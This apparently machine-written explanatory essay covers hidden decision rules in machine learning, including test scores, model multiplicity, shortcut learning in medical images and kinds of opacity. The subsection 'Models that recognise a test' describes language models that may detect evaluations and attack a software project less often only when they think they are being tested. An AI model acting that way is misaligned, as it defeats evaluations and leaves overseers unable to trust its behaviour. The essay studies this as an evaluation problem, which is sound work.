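# Hidden decision rules in machine learning and the problem of deriving simple policies from them

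## What does it mean for a model's decision rule to be hidden?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, fitted to data by a computer, that turns inputs into a prediction or a choice. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and email providers use them to catch spam. Every model has a decision rule, which is the pattern by which its outputs depend on its inputs. Some models are simple enough that anyone can see the rule by reading the model. The rule is hidden when nobody can state it, not even the engineers who built the model and can show that it works. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a model opaque, meaning that a given person does not know, or cannot grasp, what matters about how it reaches its outputs. Opacity has several kinds and causes, but its basic form can be seen in how people build and test models.

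### Models, weights and tests

The makers of the spam filter start with a large collection of emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". They then choose a family of functions that each take an email and return one of the two labels. The functions differ only in the values of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. A learning algorithm starts from some initial weights, measures how far the function's answers are from the true labels (the loss), and changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The filter's rule is the function with the final weights. The makers choose the family of functions, the data and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule down.

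A computer can also fit a decision tree to the same emails. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction or an action. For example, the first question might be "Is the sender in the address book?" and, if the answer is no, the next might be "Does the message contain a link?" The training algorithm chooses the questions, and if the tree is short, a person can read the rule directly from it.

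A low loss on the training emails proves little by itself, because a flexible enough function can fit almost anything. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the extreme case of a large neural network trained on white noise, which will fit that noise closely but fail on new samples. People who use the same data to choose a function and to estimate its accuracy will tend to overestimate it. Practitioners therefore train on one part of their data and keep the rest for a held-out test, which measures performance on cases they did not use to fit the model. The test becomes unreliable if a developer looks at the held-out cases while still choosing between models. Holding out emails also leaves fewer to train on.

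Suppose the filter labels 980 of 1,000 held-out emails correctly. Its makers then have good reason to expect about the same accuracy on similar emails, even though they haven't looked at how the filter decides.

### A network small enough to read

Most of the difficulty concerns neural networks. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) describe them as networks of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

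Their smallest worked example, which they credit to an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Two units in a middle layer compute

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

and a last unit combines them:

output = h1 − 2·h2

Nine numbers define the network. Four weights of 1 connect the inputs to the middle units, two more weights (1 and −2) connect the middle units to the output, and the three biases are 0, −1 and 0. The network has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are four cases.

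| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, for instance, a + b is 2, so h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The last column shows the model's rule, which is to output 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The rule also follows from the arithmetic, because h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is 0 unless both are 1, in which case subtracting it twice cancels h1. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it.

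The phrase "exactly one of the two" is a translation of the weights, but many other sets of weights have the same translation. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it, for example, leaves every output unchanged. The rule is therefore not identical to any particular list of weights. The translation also holds only for the cases in the table. Given a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the network outputs 1, although "exactly one of the two" has no clear meaning for halves.

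### Why the translation fails for a large network

Jurafsky and Martin chose the nine numbers themselves. In a real network the training algorithm sets them, and there are far more. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the full weights of its language model Kimi K3 online in July 2026. The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases together) in 93 layers. Anyone can download these numbers, but reading them at one per second would take a little under 89,000 years.

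The number of possible input combinations is a bigger obstacle than reading speed, since a computer can do the reading. The small network was easy to translate because four rows covered every combination. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of rows. Thirty inputs give more than a billion rows, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model takes in whole documents, so nobody can tabulate all its outputs and look for the pattern, and a pattern that fits a sample of the rows may not hold for the others.

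The middle units of the small network also had plain meanings: one counted and the other detected "both". Units in a trained network come without labels, and the output of one may feed into thousands of others. A researcher who works out what a single unit responds to still has to find out what the rest of the network does with its output. Finally, English happened to have a short phrase for the function the small network computed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and nothing in that process favours functions that a short phrase can describe.

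Researchers disagree about how far they can overcome these obstacles. In late 2025 the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic wrote of language models, on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has since moved much of its effort to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither change proves that full translation is impossible, and Lindsey gives the urgency of present safety problems as a main reason for Anthropic's.

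In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) summarises results from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which holds that single units are more readable than researchers had assumed. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of network, the loss rose by only 2.9%, and most units responded in one kind of context for one kind of reason. If these results hold up, the parts of a large network will be easier to name than many people expected, but researchers would still have to show how those parts combine to form a rule.

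### Code, evidence and rule

People who argue about whether a model is "transparent" often mean different things by the word. One person may mean having the code and the weights, another having evidence that the outputs are good, and a third having a statement of the rule. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others.

The social network X supplied a public example in January 2026, when it published the code that selects posts for its "for you" feed. Outsiders could read part of the rule in an earlier release, from 2023. That program counted likes, shares and replies and weighted them by fixed factors, so that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to was worth 75. In the newer system, a neural network estimates how likely a user is to like or share a post, and the system ranks posts by those estimates. X writes in its documentation, quoted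 in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature".

Users of X immediately began to post advice on what the algorithm rewards, such as posting video or sticking to one subject. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the release. X had withheld the trained model, the training data and the current factors. Publishing the weights would have let outsiders run and test the system, but, like people who download Kimi K3, they still would not have known its decision rule. Thickstun suspects that even X's own engineers, who have access to everything, understand the rule less and less.

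Evidence that a model's outputs are good is also separate from knowledge of its rule. The spam filter's 980 correct labels are compatible with a rule about senders, a rule about wording, or some mixture that no one has thought of. Conversely, a person can know a rule perfectly without any evidence that it is a good one. "Exactly one of the two" is a complete statement of what the small network does, but it doesn't show whether the network is useful for anything.

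### From a rule to a policy

Suppose an engineer uses the network to detect a faulty temperature sensor. Two sensors sit side by side on a machine, and a and b record whether each of them reads "too hot". One morning the network outputs 1, which is a prediction that one of the sensors is broken. The decision rule is that the network outputs 1 whenever exactly one sensor reads hot. A policy, by contrast, is a rule for what to do in each situation. The engineer's policy might be to call a technician if the sensors disagree, shut the machine down if both read hot, and carry on if neither does.

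The network outputs 0 both when the two sensors read hot and when neither does. This is correct as a prediction about faulty sensors but would be disastrous as a guide to action, because two hot readings call for an emergency stop and no hot readings call for no action. Whoever writes the policy has to bring in knowledge of what is at stake, which is not in the weights. Grote and colleagues make the same distinction between predictions and decisions. A doctor or judge who receives a model's output usually has other evidence and has to combine the two.

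Some models output actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over a sequence of actions, for example by playing a game many thousands of times and collecting a point for each win. Researchers call the resulting function a policy, and the term fits because the function specifies an action for every situation. But when the function is a large neural network, a person can follow the policy only by running the network and taking the action it outputs.

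A policy is usable, by contrast, if a person can learn, remember and apply it without running the model. The engineer's three instructions are usable. Whether a longer rule is usable depends on who has to apply it and under what pressure, so usability, like opacity, is relative to a person.

A simple, stated rule is useful even when a model already exists. A medic in a remote place may have no computer or connection to run the model, but can still follow a rule. A teacher can explain a rule to trainees, who learn little by copying outputs. An expert can check it against what she knows about the subject and may spot a condition that makes no sense, which is hard to do with a column of scores. A stated rule also helps when conditions change. If the factory replaces one of its sensors with a type that runs warm, a technician who knows that the policy depends on the two sensors agreeing can see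 at once that it needs adjusting. Someone who has only the outputs may not find out until there are false alarms.

The law can also help keep a decision rule hidden. A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. It refused to disclose more, claiming trade secrecy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, among other things.

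In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that European data-protection law gives a customer the right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an account is much less than a usable policy, since it may explain one refusal without letting the customer predict the next. Still, a company that can print its model's weights but cannot put its rule into words may have trouble complying.

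Finding out which rule a model follows is a different problem from deriving a policy that a person can use. Someone may solve the first without getting any closer to solving the second. For example, the tables that list a best move for every chess position with only a few pieces left are exact and open to inspection, but they are far too long for anyone to memorise. Conversely, a short rule might serve people well in practice even though the model it came from works in some other way that nobody has managed to describe.

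## What does a good test score show about how a model decides?

The makers of the spam filter could expect about 98% accuracy on similar emails without knowing how it decides, because statisticians can estimate how reliable a held-out score is without that knowledge. But the score is weak evidence about the decision rule, because many different rules can produce the same score, including some that no user would accept.

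### What the score guarantees

Let p be a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of all cases of a certain kind that it gets right. Testers draw n of these cases at random, run the model on them, and write down 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each entry is then like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on 1 with probability p, and the test score is the average of n tosses. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such an average is likely to stray from p:

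P(|score − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 independent test cases, t is about 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. With the spam filter's 1,000 emails, the margin is 4.3 points. Grote and colleagues stress that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. An unlucky sample can still mislead the testers, and they may be unable to tell.

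The formula uses only whether each of the model's answers was right or wrong, so the same results give the same margin for a decision tree with three questions and a network with trillions of weights. Statistical theory also offers guarantees about scores on training data, but these become useless for functions as flexible as deep networks, so evaluation relies mostly on the held-out test.

The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent and come from the population in which people will use the model. Developers can break these conditions by accident. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model that screens photographs of the retina for 15 diseases. On held-out photographs, its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is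 guessing and 1 is perfect.) In a clinical check on 68 cases, it got only 64.7% right. One reason was that photographs of the same patient were in both the training data and the test data. When the developers kept each patient's photographs together, the AUC fell only slightly, but a stricter measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

### Many rules with the same score

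Suppose that the testers make no such mistakes and find two yes-or-no models that are each 90% accurate. Whenever the models disagree on a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 20% of cases, the sum of their error rates. On 1,000 cases, each model makes 100 errors, and the two disagree on 200 cases if they have no errors in common and on none if they make all the same errors. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved more generally that if the best model has error rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases.

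The smallest example uses the "exactly one of the two" pattern from the faulty temperature sensors. A single unit cannot compute this pattern, but it can get three of the four rows right in four different ways.

| a | b | Correct answer | "At least one" | "Only a" | "Only b" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
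| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, all four rules are exactly 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on half the cases, and all four never agree on the same row. A bigger test would not help anyone choose between them, because they are equally accurate.

Models that differ in how they use the data can predict about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. He gave the example of a researcher who has 30 measurements and wants the five that best predict some quantity. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each leads to a different conclusion about which measurements matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the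 same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that predict about equally well on the same data. Researchers choose a small tolerance ε and include every model whose error is within ε of the lowest error achieved by any model of that type. Some of these models may be much simpler than others.

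How much near-best models disagree about real people varies widely. Marx and colleagues studied an American dataset on reoffending, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from it for more than 17% of the people, and for 44% the prediction depended on which near-best model one chose.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much more agreement in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk assessment system since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they derived 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy in training. Each rule adds up whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two rules picked at random agreed 91% of the time on average. The paper's formula gives a minimum of 57%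 for 78 models that are wrong 30% of the time. All 78 rules agreed for nearly 70% of the people, and most of the disagreement concerned people whose totals were close to the threshold.

Even so, the rules gave widely different points for the same facts about a person. Two rules can match on nearly everyone and still weigh the evidence differently. Someone who wanted to tell a prisoner why he was rated high-risk would have to pick one of several explanations. The same problem arises outside prisons. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on the subject, reports that explanations of models from one Rashomon set often conflict about which inputs mattered most.

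### When equally good models part ways

A user may not mind that two models follow different rules if they give the same answers in every case that will ever arise, but the difference can matter when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently once the data change.

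One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, for example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 (0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1) fits the data as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20 (0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1). Both versions will also do very well when tested on held-out days from the first few weeks. In the standard epidemic model, however, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak if people stay infectious for 5 days, and about 30% if they stay infectious for 20.

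D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Their accuracy on the usual test was almost identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51% of images, compared with about 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. On heavily pixelated test images, the spread in accuracy between copies was more than twenty times larger, and a copy's accuracy on the usual test did not clearly predict its accuracy on these images.

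They saw something similar in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

These models are now old. In the same study, copies of a larger classifier pre-trained on 300 million images disagreed much less, though still about 25% of the time on ObjectNet. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that standard ImageNet training gives models whose true accuracy varies by only about 0.03 points from seed to seed, so when one copy beats another on a particular test set, that is mostly luck. The differences are larger when the test data come from a different source than the training data. This fits the earlier argument by D'Amour and colleagues that the ordinary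 score can accurately measure performance on familiar cases without distinguishing between models that will behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

Models in use often receive unfamiliar cases. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of cases a model receives between testing and use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several medical examples. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the neighbourhood and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask for an examination. Sometimes the model causes the shift, for example when a government imposes a lockdown because the model forecast rising infections.

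### Shortcuts in medical images

Some hidden rules would immediately alarm a model's users if they could read them. In shortcut learning, a model becomes accurate by relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but not in other settings. Some of the clearest cases involve hospital X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

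The scores were already a warning sign before the network was tested on the Indiana images. Its AUC was 0.805 on the New York images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because, in a mixture, knowing the hospital helps. Ranking the mixed images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to identify, since another network, trained to recognise where an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the New York and NIH X-rays.

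To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, the researchers built training sets with controlled rates. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the pooled score rose but the gain did not carry over to Indiana, so the shortcut would have looked like an improvement on an ordinary held-out test.

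Two years later, researchers rushed to train networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell positive from negative. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

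The researchers then edited the images to find the cause. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. Pasting the marker from a positive image into a negative one raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the networks relied partly on the marker.

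*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar experiment in which the researchers tried to remove the obvious clues by cropping the images to the lungs and not mixing children with adults. Their networks could still exploit differences between the data sources. The researchers suggest, but have not shown, that an X-ray machine reserved for COVID-19 patients might leave a recognisable signature in its images.

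### Predicting planets without Newton's law

In the X-ray cases, a radiologist can say which features a good rule should use. Physics allows a more exact comparison because the true law is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-weight network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on held-out solar systems.

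Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should need little further training to predict forces. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from a larger set of systems and used a computer search to find the formula that best described its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include the distance, and one of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

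So how did the network predict the orbits? A planet's path is very nearly an ellipse, as Kepler found decades before Newton explained it, and someone who can fit an ellipse to past positions can extend it without any idea of force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that networks can do either, depending on how much of the past they receive. Suppose a network sees only the last two positions. If no force acted, the planet would repeat its last step, so the network has to work out how far gravity bends the path:

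next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Liu and colleagues could recover the gravitational force almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network restricted in this way. In a network that saw 100 positions, they could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well.

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by test score would therefore reject the one that came closer to Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to another design choice, because Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and the network never properly learned which bins were neighbours. The 2025 result still shows that almost perfect prediction was no evidence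 that this network had learned physical laws, but the 2026 experiments mean that one can't conclude from it that such networks are unable to learn them. The 2026 evidence is also limited, because a network may not use a quantity that can be read from its activity.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Two different boards can permit the same moves, so training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish between them.

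### What stronger tests add

Tests revealed most of these shortcuts, so part of the remedy is to test more widely. The obvious first step is to use data from a new site, since the Indiana images revealed a weakness that the pooled test did not. But the same shortcut can work at a new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both of their datasets. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can score well on the outside test without using the lungs in the image. New sites may also have too few cases for a precise estimate. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so when a network trained on NIH images scored 0.725 there, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

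Targeted tests, which change one thing and hold the rest fixed as the marker swap did, can reveal part of the decision rule itself. D'Amour and colleagues tested language models this way on rating how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. Across copies of the model with nearly equal accuracy, the correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The copies had picked up the stereotype to very different degrees, which their ordinary test scores did not show.

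A test with altered data can rule out a shortcut only if someone already suspects it. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. For chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores alone gave none, and the researchers warn that a network may look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature of it.

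Randomised trials test whether using a model helps patients. Investigators randomly assign some doctors or patients to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare the patients' outcomes. Grote and colleagues regard this as the ideal way to find out whether a model helps clinicians decide more reliably, because a test of predictions leaves out how people react to them. A trial could catch a harmful rule that looks fine in old records, such as one that treats asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients because hospitals used to give those with asthma extra care. The result applies to the hospitals that took part and the version of the model they used. Hatherley points out that retraining a model on new data can lower its accuracy, and that two patients with identical records can get different answers before and after retraining, so an update may replace the rule that passed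 the trial. A successful trial also doesn't reveal the model's rule, though some philosophers think a hidden rule is perfectly acceptable if the model is reliable.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models create a further difficulty because their inputs can contain clues that they are being tested. By 2026, evaluators had found signs that some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose investigators give an older and a newer model the same test, in which each has the chance to attack a software project. The newer model attacks less often, but it also writes more often that it is being tested.

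Such a result may mean that the newer model is less prone to attack in general, or only when the input looks like a test. The rules "never attack" and "never attack in what looks like a test" produce the same outputs in every test that the model recognises, and differ only in real use. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart, because it narrows Hoeffding's margin around a figure that may not apply outside the test.

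A model can tell a test from real use only if the two differ in some detectable way. This difference is another distribution shift, and a clue in the instructions plays the same part as the side marker on an X-ray. A model's statement that it is in a test does not prove that the clue affected what it did. The clue's effect could be studied in the same way as the marker's, by changing the clue and leaving the task alone. For example, the investigators could tell the newer model that the project belongs to a real person outside the test, and count the attacks again. If the rate stayed the same, that clue probably made little difference, but the model might still be responding to others that were left unchanged.

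## What kinds of opacity are there, and what causes them?

People can fail to understand a model for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans and uses it to decide who gets a credit card. The bank refuses Ana based on the network's output. She does not know why, because the bank keeps the model secret. The clerk who tells her has access to the model but cannot read code. The engineer who built it can read the code and the weights but still cannot say what rule the network applies. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have drawn up several overlapping lists of the kinds of opacity.

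### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of the definitions go back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. The bank's model can therefore be opaque to Ana but not to an auditor, or opaque to the auditor in March but not in June.

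In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. For example, no human can examine every step of a long simulation. But if mathematicians found a formula that solved the simulation's equations directly, nobody would need to follow the steps.

Taken literally, the definition does not distinguish someone who lacks one relevant fact from someone who lacks them all. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the bank example better because the engineer knows more than Ana. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in this tradition attribute opacity to people's limitations, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes.

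### Secrecy, skill and scale

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by their cause. The first arises when companies or states keep a model secret. The second arises when people lack the technical skill to read a model, even if they have access to it. The third arises because machine learning adjusts many weights together over many inputs, which does not match how people reason, usually with a few factors at a time.

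In real cases, one cause of opacity can also occur without the others. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites it as a model closed to outsiders because a company owns it, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Kimi K3 is the opposite case, since anyone can download its weights but nobody can put its rule into words.

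Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the example of a refused credit card and asks who could find out the reason. If the bank could give the reason but chooses not to, Müller calls the opacity "shallow" and treats it as a matter of power. A court can end it with an order, as the Court of Justice tried to do for the customer in Austria. If the bank's own analysts do not know the reason either, Müller calls the opacity "standard", and a court order will produce only the model's weights.

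Opacity can also differ in what an outsider doesn't know. *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2022) counts a model as opaque if a person lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. "Input" here means mainly the training data, so a user who understands every layer of a face-recognition network may still not know which faces its makers trained it on. The paper's example of an opaque output is a network that identifies two photographs as different people when the user knows they show the same person. This definition seems too broad, because a person can understand a model completely and still know that its output is wrong.

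### Rules too complex to grasp and rules that make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. An inscrutable model is too complex for anyone to grasp. People can follow a nonintuitive model, but it relies on statistical relationships that make no sense to them.

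Suppose the bank replaces its network with an eight-line scoring rule, and one line takes off five points if the applicant typed her name without capital letters. Ana can now work out her own score and see exactly why she didn't get the card. But neither she nor the bank knows what capital letters have to do with repaying a debt. They would have to study borrowers, not the model, to find out whether the pattern reflects carelessness, a certain kind of phone, or chance.

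*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five features that other writers have blamed for making neural networks inscrutable. Networks are very large, they calculate with continuous quantities, their outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs, their hidden units have no fixed meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each feature by adding it to a model that everyone can read and checking whether the model becomes unreadable.

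Most of the features that might cause opacity can appear in a decision tree that is still readable. A short tree can test whether someone is over a certain height, which is a continuous quantity. It can also label red cylinders and blue boxes "1" and everything else "0", a pattern that no simple weighted sum can produce. It can include a question about mass, even though mass combines volume and density. But size does cause opacity, because nobody can follow a tree with a million nested questions. Size has the same effect on a model that only weighs words in film reviews. A reader can understand that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, but can't keep track of thousands of each. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a rule opaque, and offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is opaque in this way.

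The hypothesis is about whether an expert can explain a model's outputs by inspecting it. The rule about capital letters does not refute it, since an expert can trace the five points to their source, but it does show that a small model can be puzzling in another sense. Size also does not determine how hard it will be to find a rule that describes a model. A tree with a million branches that all end in "refuse" can be described in one word once someone notices the pattern.

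### The algorithm, the code and the run

A customer who knows the bank's rule may still not know what happened to her application. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing the algorithm, knowing how programmers wrote it in code, and knowing how that code ran on particular hardware and data.

Suppose the bank publishes its scoring rule, which gives ten points for an income above 30,000 euros a year. A programmer mistakenly has the program compare monthly income with that figure, so almost nobody gets the points. Everyone can read the algorithm, but only someone who reads the code can discover why so many applicants fail. The programmer corrects the mistake, but on the day Ana applies, the connection to the credit register drops, and the program records her credit history as zero years and refuses her application. The published rule is sensible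 and the code matches it, so anyone trying to find out why she was refused would need a log of that run.

Conversely, the engineer can record every number that the original network computed for Ana, and so know the run completely, yet have no idea what the general rule is. Creel therefore recommends asking which kind of transparency a task needs. For example, finding a fault may require a log of the run, while advising future applicants requires the algorithm.

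### How training produced the weights

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing what a neural network has learned from not knowing how training changed it in response to the data. Søgaard, who quotes Boge, makes a similar distinction. A network is opaque in inference if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and opaque in training if they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. So Ana could ask for two kinds of reason. The first might be that her debts are high for her income, and the second that past customers with records like hers did not repay.

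Søgaard argues that these two kinds of opacity are independent. It is possible, though extremely unlikely, for a network's random starting weights to match exactly the weights that another network reached after months of training. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, although only one of them had been trained. Conversely, a network with only two weights is easy to read, but nobody may be able to tell which of a million training examples, in which order, produced its final weights.

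Stein and Raidl call the lack of understanding of the training process "learning opacity". They attribute it to feedback, sensitivity to the starting point, and dependence on the data, which are features that training shares with complex natural systems such as animal populations.

A formula from population biology shows how much a starting point can matter. Let x be the size of a population as a share of its maximum, and let each generation follow from the last:

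next x = 4 · x · (1 − x)

If the population starts at 0.51, it is 0.530 after ten generations, but if it starts at 0.52, it is 0.996. In a neural network, the method engineers use to draw the random starting weights matters most. Many older networks pass each unit's sum through the function tanh, whose slope is 1 at zero but only about 0.00018 at 5. Each change to a weight is proportional to this slope, so the weights leading into a unit whose sum starts at 5 may change more than 5,000 times more slowly than they would at zero. If many units start out like this, the network hardly learns. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues in which a network learned with one method of drawing the weights but failed with another that differed in a single setting.

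If the method stays the same, the engineer can often predict how accurate the next copy will be, as with the ImageNet classifiers, but not which applicants it will turn down.

Feedback arises because the right change to one weight depends on all the others. At each step, training changes a weight by

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

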